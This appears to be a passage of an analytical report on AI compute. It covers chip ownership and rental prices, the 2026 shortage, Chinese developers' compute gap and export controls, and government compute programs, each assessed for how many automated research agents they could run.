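The leaders' budgets are also growing. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and estimates that its compute spending grows fourfold a year. An actor with $100 million a year has 1/400 of that budget. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic to $640 billion a year, which seems hardly possible. But even if Anthropic's spending only doubled each year, an actor still spending $100 million would have 1/1,600 of Anthropic's budget after two years, although it could run 25 times as many agents as before.

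Leaders can also adopt any efficient method that others publish while keeping their own secret. They can spend their savings on longer reasoning or larger models instead of more copies. By the time a university can afford the original fleet, the leaders will probably be running more and better agents.

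## Which companies own, use and rent AI chips

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, own almost none of them. They rent chips from cloud companies. An organization that has open weights but no hardware can do the same on a smaller scale, if a cloud company has spare chips and is willing to rent them out.

### The owners

Five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google alone about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs, which Google designs itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. The remaining owners include specialist clouds such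 as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out Nvidia chips.

Hyperscalers mainly rent out their chips, use them in their own AI laboratories, and use them to run products such as recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can't show which of these uses takes the most compute. A company's stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to how much AI research it does.

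### The largest users

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover the five developers that probably had the most compute. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100e in use (median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
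| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the power each type draws and the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e.

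The figure for Anthropic's capacity relies on a guess by OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only 42% of OpenAI's. The bill may be lower because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, and because it rents many Amazon and Google chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's compute the laboratory gets. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

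Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but some chips were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating total at 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million, or 22% to 30% of the operating total. Adding Google DeepMind and Meta brings the labs' combined use to 6.1 million, or 38% to 51%.

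At the lower share, about 10 million H100e were outside the five laboratories. Epoch thinks much of this compute went to smaller language-model developers, hosts of open-weight models, recommender systems, image and video generators, and work in biology and robotics. Most of the world's AI compute is thus outside the leading laboratories, but many of these chips belong to the same five hyperscalers, so a few companies decide who gets to use them.

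The leaders' share probably grew in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, three times its 2025 budget. If its capacity quadrupled, as it had in each of the two previous years, OpenAI would end 2026 with about 7 million H100e. Epoch expected the world's stock to grow only about threefold. In Epoch's simple illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continued, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

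Supply is also growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's whole stock nine months earlier. In the same quarter, the five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditures, 118% more than a year before (Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026)).

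### Renting chips by the hour

Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, tracks what customers pay to rent a chip. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports its prices for 7 September, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives the increases between January and late October:

| Chip | Price per hour, September 2026 | Increase since January |
|---|---|---|
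| H100 | $3.28 | 35% |
| H200 | $4.56 | 160% |
| B200 | $6.75 | 120% |

The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory. In September it cost 39% more to rent, and its price had risen much faster over the year. Both facts fit the earlier finding that memory often limits the number of agents.

A server with eight H200s costs about $6,100 a week at the September price, which many university groups could afford. The 90 Blackwell chips needed to run a thousand agents with long contexts would cost $5.3 million a year at $6.75 an hour per chip, instead of the $3.9 million estimated earlier.

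Small customers may pay more than these averages. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of completed deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A customer who can't negotiate the advertised price down would pay almost 30% more than the index price.

Large customers get lower prices by committing for years. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand exceeded that capacity in 2026, it bought another $5 billion of compute at short notice and paid significantly more for it. An organization that decides to start a large research program after a capable open-weight model comes out could wait a year or more for a long contract or, like Anthropic, pay the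 higher price for whatever is available now.

Cloud providers can install hardware fairly fast once they have it. CoreWeave needed about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Most of the wait is therefore probably for chips that other customers have already reserved.

### Buying tokens from a host

An organization can also pay a host by the token to run the model. The hyperscalers' clouds offer open-weight models this way, and Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6. Agents read far more than they write, so input adds to the cost. Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from K2.6, together with the input a coding agent needs, if the host discounts most of the repeated text. That is about $12 per million output tokens, including input.

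At that price, an agent writing 35 tokens per second costs $36 a day, and a thousand of them cost $13 million a year. Renting enough B200s at the September price to run the same agents with short contexts would cost about $1.5 million a year. But anyone renting by the year also pays for the chips when no agent is working, so buying tokens is cheaper than renting if the agents work less than about 12% of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, because rented chips also have to process new input and someone has to keep the servers running.

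Buying tokens therefore suits a university that wants a thousand agents for a week or two. It is less useful for research on the model itself, because hosts usually serve the standard version and a group that has changed the weights may have to rent chips.

### A provider's power to refuse

Cloud companies can turn customers away, and the company that makes their chips can do so indirectly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has told its cloud partners worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the report, and the rule reportedly applies only to new contracts. A source told CNBC about a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

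A customer refused by one cloud can still rent from others that have chips. In one week of October, 34 providers advertised H100s. But most of them depend on Nvidia for their next chips, so Nvidia could impose a rule that cuts a customer off from many of them at once. A government could do much the same by regulating the clouds. People who run open-weight models on rented chips could therefore lose access, much as users of closed models can, even if the license allows them to use the model.

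### Demand, supply and the shortage

The number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared this with growth in the supply of tokens from a model like Kimi K2.6, which it expected to be 3.4-fold a year. If both rates held, demand would almost triple relative to supply each year.

The starting levels are much less certain. Epoch assumed that 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers use AI every day, as in a 2025 survey. If each of these daily users used as many tokens as an average Meta employee, together they would need about 200 million output tokens per second. If each instead spent $300 a day, the amount Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, on K2.6, they would need 4 billion.

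At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell racks could generate about 6 billion tokens per second for requests with 25,000 input tokens, enough to meet either estimate of demand. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply grew 3.4-fold, the higher estimate would overtake supply in less than five months and the lower one in a little over three years. For requests with 128,000 input tokens, the racks could generate only 500 million tokens per second, so the higher estimate was already eight times the supply.

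Both growth rates have weaknesses. The token counts mix large and small models, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. If much of the growth came from small models, demand for large ones grew more slowly than tenfold. Supply for agents may also be growing faster than Epoch assumed in May, since its later index shows a 4.6-fold increase in a year. Even at that rate, if the tenfold figure were right, demand would more than double relative to supply each year.

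Rental prices are stronger evidence of a shortage because they come from actual deals. A chip normally loses value as better ones appear, but by late October even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. Buyers who couldn't get newer chips had turned to the H100, raising its price by 22% in the month to early September. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even with record spending.

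It is harder to tell how long the shortage will last. In the 30 days before Ornn's September reading, the H100's price ranged from about $2.50 to over $3, so a few months of increases may not be a lasting trend. High prices also encourage companies to build more data centers, but a project started now won't add chips for some time.

### Who is priced out first

Epoch expects ordinary users to move to smaller, cheaper models during a shortage, while large models go to the customers who earn the most from them, such as software companies. Anthropic has already lowered its usage limits at peak hours. The first AI research organizations to lose access will probably be those with fixed budgets and no long-term contracts, including most university groups and many start-ups.

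Higher hourly prices limit the group's experiments more than its agents. In late October a fixed budget bought 45% as many B200 hours as in January, and 38% as many H200 hours. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability 3.2-fold a year, each hour did about 2.6 times as much agent work in October as in January, so the group could still run about as many agents of the same ability. But it could afford fewer than half as many training runs of a fixed size.

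The size of an order also affects how hard it is to find chips. At the September price, the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on extra compute would rent about 340,000 B200s for three months. A group that needs 90 chips can't outbid such a customer, but any provider with two free racks could serve it. A start-up that needs 5,000 of the newest chips in one place has far fewer sellers to choose from and competes directly with the largest companies, so it may have more trouble finding chips than the university does.

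### Moving chips from customers to research

The leading developers could devote more compute to research without buying any chips if they stopped serving customers. Customers used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so stopping sales would have freed about 870,000 H100e. Based on Epoch's estimate of OpenAI's mix of chips, that includes the equivalent of about 3,000 Blackwell racks, enough to run between 2.4 million and 8.7 million agents on a model as efficient as Kimi K2.6.

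This would double OpenAI's research compute, but with a parallelization exponent λ of 0.5, research would go only 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic would gain less, because serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Moving all of that to research would increase research compute by about 40% and speed up progress by about a fifth.

The developer may also lack control over some of that capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and this used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch notes that a developer may be unable to reassign such chips to research.

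Google has the largest reserve. It probably had about 4 million H100e of chips running at the end of 2025, two and a half times what Google DeepMind used. If Google gave DeepMind all of them, research might go about 1.6 times as fast at λ = 0.5. But Google would have to switch off systems that support its advertising business and break contracts with cloud customers, including Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121 billion with Google.

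Stopping sales would also cut off the money that pays for the chips. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year, so it could probably go without customers for more than a year. But its later bills are much larger. Its commitments total $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

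A partial shift seems more likely. A developer could raise prices, tighten limits for the customers who pay least, or run research agents at night when fewer people use its products. Cloud owners could keep more new chips for their own laboratories as contracts expire. OpenAI and Anthropic have multiyear agreements that protect them for a while, but a university renting by the hour could lose its chips as soon as the owner had a better use for them.

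## Chinese developers with strong open models and fewer chips

Chinese AI developers have had far fewer chips than their American rivals for years, yet their models have trailed the American ones by only about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Their record is the best existing evidence of how much a chip shortage holds back a developer that already has strong models. But so far it shows only how quickly they can reproduce abilities that a leader has already released, not whether they could match the pace of a company whose agents do most of its research.

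### The compute gap

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or a little more than 1 million H100 equivalents. Each of the top American hyperscalers owned more than that, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute that year as Anthropic did. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, so they could not buy a comparable stock of chips even if the United States lifted its export controls.

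Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e in November 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which alone has about as much compute as all Chinese companies legally owned a year earlier. Epoch AI worked out how much power Horinger could use from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and estimated from Huawei's sales that it holds around 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones (Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*). According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data center had about as much capacity in August 2024 as Horinger has now, so Horinger is roughly two years behind. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100e for a larger site in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may own, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

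Huawei can't make up the difference soon. One of its chairmen said it lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. In that case, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte.

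The gap is probably smaller for running agents than these figures suggest, because agents need memory more than arithmetic. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia (TechNode (2026)). Together, they would match only about 80,000 H100e in arithmetic speed, but each chip has 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Applying the earlier calculation for a GB200 rack to 72 of these chips gives about 340 Kimi K2.6 agents with long contexts. Nvidia's rack could run 800, but it has five times the arithmetic speed.

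The whole site could then run about 750,000 agents, 25 times as many as Anthropic had on its main internal platform in August 2026. The real number would be lower, since the calculation assumes that Huawei's chips run as efficiently as Nvidia's, and Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek also wants the chips to serve its users. But even a tenth of that number would be a large research fleet. Running experiments is harder, because DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on these chips, and Epoch expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

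### Smuggled, bought and rented chips

Smugglers brought about 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch estimated the amount smuggled in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Epoch reduced this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second used estimates of how many sellers trade on China's gray market and how many chips each sells in a year, and gave 700,000.

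The interval is wide mainly because the detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Customs records suggest that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies can, in principle, buy some advanced American chips legally. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, up to half the volume shipped to American customers. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this could allow exports of up to a million chips, nearly doubling the stock that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. According to IFP, Chinese developers could use H200s to build supercomputers that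 perform about as well as the top American ones, but training would cost roughly 50% more and inference one to five times as much.

The two governments' conditions largely rule out these sales. Buyers may use the H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, Tom's Hardware reports. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia says it is "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-center market.

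Renting chips abroad has been easier. IFP estimates that foreign clouds gave Chinese users access to about 1 million H100e in 2026, and before the latest US rule it expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*). ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* had earlier estimated a lower total for China from both supply and demand:

| Chips counted | H100e | Date | Estimate |
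|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China | just over 1 million | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled | 0.66 million | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| All sources, including rented chips | 2.5–2.8 million | 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| All sources, including rented chips | 4.6 million | later in 2026 | IFP |
| All sources, including rented chips | 8.8 million | 2027 (forecast) | IFP |

Even ChinaTalk's total is more than the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But competing Chinese companies split these chips, so no single developer has as much computing power as OpenAI.

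A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could cut off much of the computing power that Chinese developers rent. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies headquartered in China access to computing power above a set limit (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s, and operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

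750 H100s have about the same arithmetic speed as four GB200 racks, which can run between 3,300 and 12,000 Kimi K2.6 agents with long contexts. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run a useful number of agents without a license, but not the thousands of chips that large experiments need. Data centers that share workloads count as one, so splitting a bigger job among several sites may not avoid the need for a license.

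Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, while data centers elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). If these reports are right, the rules already keep Chinese developers from using idle chips. It is too early to tell how much this will slow them down.

### How developers with less compute keep up

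The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips rented abroad. IFP calculates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute. The actual lead is about six and a half months shorter, which IFP attributes to Chinese developers' distillation of American models. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same number of months, distillation makes up for two of them and is worth about as much as four times the compute.

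Epoch AI also estimates that distillation gives a several-fold benefit, and doubts that anything else helps compute-poor developers much more than it helps the leaders. A chip shortage does push developers toward efficient designs, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache. They may also take risks that leaders would avoid in training runs that cost many times as much. But the leaders can run more experiments, pay higher salaries and adopt whatever others publish. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs.

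Copying published ideas can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of its very rough guess for o1. A follower still has to work out which details matter and then train a new model. This might take three months, while the leaders keep advancing.

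Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, which lets followers skip much of the trial and error that leaders can't avoid. American developers now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples written by its strongest model. But the student model has to be fairly large to perform well. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

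Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It claims that new defenses have since cut this data collection by 90% to 99%, but it expects people to find ways around them. Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because a developer that copies Claude can keep closing the gap but will struggle to get ahead (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*).

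### If the leaders' research happens inside their own fleets

Efficient design would still work if the leaders' progress came mainly from running many agents. A Chinese developer could have its own agents search for more efficient architectures, and each one they found would let it run more agents on the same chips. But a leader with 16 times the compute could run 16 times as many agents on the same search.

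A released model shows followers that something is possible, but they also learn from papers, conversations and researchers who change jobs. If agents made most of the discoveries, copying ideas would become harder, because fewer people might know the details well enough to take them to a rival.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model. ChinaTalk estimates that if American developers held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. A developer can also sell a weakened version, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research. Coding would be the hardest ability to protect because customers have to see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, and others can train on those records even if the developer hides the model's reasoning. So Chinese developers could probably still build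 a competent research agent, but some months late.

Chinese developers' lag would matter more if research sped up. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the seven-month lag, for a total of about nine, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. If the leaders' pace doubled and the lag stayed at nine months, Chinese developers would be behind by as much progress as the leaders now make in 18 months. If the leaders also delayed releases by another six months, that figure would rise to 30 months. Chinese developers would still advance as fast as the leaders, because they could learn the next step from each release.

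If the leaders stopped releasing models altogether, Chinese developers would depend on their own research. If both sides had equally good agents and divided their chips in the same way, a leader with 16 times the compute would progress four times as fast at λ = 0.5, 2.3 times as fast at λ = 0.3, and nine times as fast at λ = 0.8. The follower's lag would keep growing. The steady seven-month lag of recent years is good evidence that a developer can produce a strong model with a fraction of the leaders' compute while the leaders sell access to theirs, but it is little evidence of how the same developer would do if the leaders stopped releasing models.

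AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, thinks China would be in a strong position if an intelligence explosion didn't happen until the 2030s, when the country might be making many more of its own chips. Epoch thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years.

A shortage of chips can also be a reason to publish weights. In July 2025, demand for Kimi K2 slowed Moonshot's service so much that the company publicly acknowledged it. Because the weights were open, customers could use the model through hosts with more hardware (Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*). If Moonshot published the weights of a model that could do automated research, Google or Microsoft could run many more copies of it than Moonshot.

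## Government compute programs as possible runners of automated research

A government could run automated research on sovereign compute, meaning AI chips it owns, pays for or directs. Most governments have little of it. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

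Foreign companies control some of that 18% too. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University count in which American companies run 87 of the world's AI computing hubs (about two thirds), Chinese companies 39, and European companies six.

Governments and universities used to own most of the large machines. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, but the trend is strong. The computing power of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, the best public machine's computing power halves relative to the best company machine's every two years.

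In May 2025 the largest known public-sector machine was El Capitan, which the US Department of Energy uses for nuclear weapons research. It had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Colossus had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation, so El Capitan was equivalent to fewer than 50,000 H100s. That is about 4% of the capacity of today's largest data center, Colossus 2.

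### Chips installed and chips announced

The table lists the main programs outside China. Chip counts for Stargate UAE assume 2 kilowatts per chip, and those for the EU's gigafactories assume that the machine they have to exceed is JUPITER, in Germany. A dash means there is no firm figure.

| Program | Chips running or due in 2026 | Larger plans | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | about 24,000 in JUPITER, the largest | 19 factories in all | JUPITER opened in 2025 |
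| EU AI gigafactories | none | up to seven, with 72,000–96,000 each | open around late 2028 |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, the largest machine | twentyfold expansion | by 2030 |
| IndiaAI Mission | over 38,000, mostly in private clouds | – | available by late 2025 |
| Stargate UAE | about 100,000 (200 MW) | about 500,000 (1 GW) | first phase due in 2026 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | about 6,000 | about 21,000 | late 2026, then from mid-2027 |
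| Noetra (Japan) | – | about 27,500 | first large model around fiscal 2028 |
| South Korea | about 13,000 ordered in 2025 | about 50,000 for the government | in stages |
| Canada | – | C$2 billion for computing | announced in 2024 |
| US Department of Energy | about 44,000 in El Capitan | 100,000 in Solstice, 10,000 in Equinox | Equinox planned for 2026 |

The chip counts include different generations. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use Nvidia's GH200, which equals about one H100e, while a Blackwell chip equals about 2.5. Noetra plans to use Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

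The gigafactories are the largest European plan. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, requires each one to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factory, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that up to three projects can each get as much as €1 billion from the EU. These projects start with up to twice the chips of the top AI factory and must later reach at least four times that number.

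The money may not cover so many chips. The EU and its member states offer up to €10 billion and hope for at least €20 billion from private investors, or about $35 billion in total. Dean estimates that a Blackwell chip costs $50,000, in which case the money would pay for 700,000 chips, or 100,000 for each of seven sites. But Leicht (2026) estimates nearly $100,000 per chip including the data center. At that price, the money would pay for only about 50,000 chips per site. The seven sites together would then have roughly 0.9 million H100e, about half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

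These programs are also late. EuroHPC JU has moved the deadline for one group of bids from 12 November 2026 to 4 February 2027 because some member states still had to settle their budgets. Winning projects then have about 18 months to open. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so over 18 months a fixed-size project's share of new supply falls to one-fourth of what it was.

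### Two programs converted into agents

Even modest government programs could run large fleets of automated researchers if they devoted their chips to research. Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, is installing about 6,000 Blackwell B300 chips in the last quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). In Japan, a state agency selected Noetra, a venture with investment from 44 companies and organizations, to develop AI models for robots. Noetra plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Rubin chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

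The next table uses the earlier figure of 800 Kimi K2.6 agents with long contexts per 72 Blackwell chips, and assumes that a Rubin chip runs 2.2 times as many agents as a Blackwell chip. It also assumes that both programs give 10% of their chips to agents and the rest to experiments. A medium test again takes 200 chip-days. A conservative assumption is that Rubin chips are no faster than Blackwell chips at training.

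| | Humain's first 6,000 chips | Noetra's 27,500 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agents if every chip ran agents | 67,000 | 670,000 |
| Agents on 10% of the chips | 6,700 | 67,000 |
| Medium tests per day on the rest | 27 | 124 |
| Time to train a model with 100 billion parameters | 4 days | less than a day |
| Time for a training run the size of GPT-4.5's | 9 months to 3 years | 2 to 9 months |

Noetra could use a tenth of its chips to run twice as many agents as the 30,000 on Anthropic's main internal platform, though Anthropic's agents probably use a much larger model. If the first open-weight model able to do automated research needs 11 to 58 times as much hardware per agent as assumed here, Noetra could run 1,200 to 6,100 agents and Humain 120 to 600. Humain's figures are also somewhat overestimated because its chips come in servers of eight instead of full racks.

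Either program could therefore do useful research on fine-tuning, serving software and small models. Large training runs are harder. Humain would have to stop almost everything else for at least most of a year to repeat a run the size of the one for GPT-4.5, which was released in early 2025.

So the number of chips doesn't rule these governments out. The harder part is getting control of enough of them for long enough.

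### Who decides what the machines do

Stargate UAE is a clear case of a country hosting far more compute than it controls. The Emirati company G42 is building it, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as part of a framework between the two governments, with American companies as partners. The UAE could ask for a share of the capacity in return for land and power. But if OpenAI fills the site with research agents, they will mainly add to OpenAI's own research capacity.

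Humain has also promised much of its capacity to others. Its order of 21,000 Rubin chips covers 70 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American client. If the chips are spread evenly, about 15,000 go to that client. Nebius, a cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 megawatts at a separate Saudi campus. Humain wants commitments from customers before it builds because they help it borrow. As a result, most of the chips will already be under contract if a government later wants them for its own research.

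In Europe, private consortia will build and run the gigafactories, and governments will buy computing time on them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public sector as an anchor customer, a large early buyer that makes it easier to attract investors. If public funding covers a third of the project and buys a third of the computing time, the public share of a 96,000-chip site is equivalent to about 32,000 chips. A consortium could include an American cloud company. KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of German AI companies, has asked EuroHPC JU to exclude consortia in which non-European cloud providers have a dominant or controlling position.

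The US Department of Energy has much more control over El Capitan, because it owns the machine and one of its laboratories operates it. Moving El Capitan to AI research would still mean postponing weapons simulations. The department's newer machines involve more private money. It announced Solstice and Equinox in October 2025 as partnerships with Nvidia and Oracle, so it may have to share them with companies.

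Most of the chips in India's government compute program, the IndiaAI Mission, are in the data centers of private cloud companies, and the program subsidizes their use. This quickly gave Indian users access to tens of thousands of chips. Combining them for one project would be difficult because they are in different places and have different owners.

### Foreign suppliers and the risk of war

Nearly all of these programs depend on American chips. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. According to Brookings, Noetra's use of Nvidia chips exposes Japan to US jurisdiction, and Washington could respond to an independent effort by attaching license conditions to advanced chips or tightening end-use rules in cloud contracts.

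The US government has already shown that it will cut off allies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and less than two weeks later Washington ordered it to end all foreign access. Washington later lifted the order. A government that runs open weights on chips on its own premises is much better protected than a customer of a closed model. Washington could refuse to sell it more chips, spare parts or support, but the existing machines would keep running the model until they broke down or became obsolete.

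The threat is therefore greatest before the chips are delivered, and most of those in the larger plans have yet to arrive. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the shortage gives the United States more leverage, because it can direct scarce chips to the uses it values most. But American companies also depend on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, materials and high-bandwidth memory that they can't easily replace. Brookings advises against using these supplies as threats, while Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints the most valuable asset a middle power can have if progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of the rest.

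Physical attack is a further risk in the Gulf. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The UAE has since decided to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026), citing Reuters. The first phase is going ahead. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes it as almost finished, but The National says its progress is unclear.

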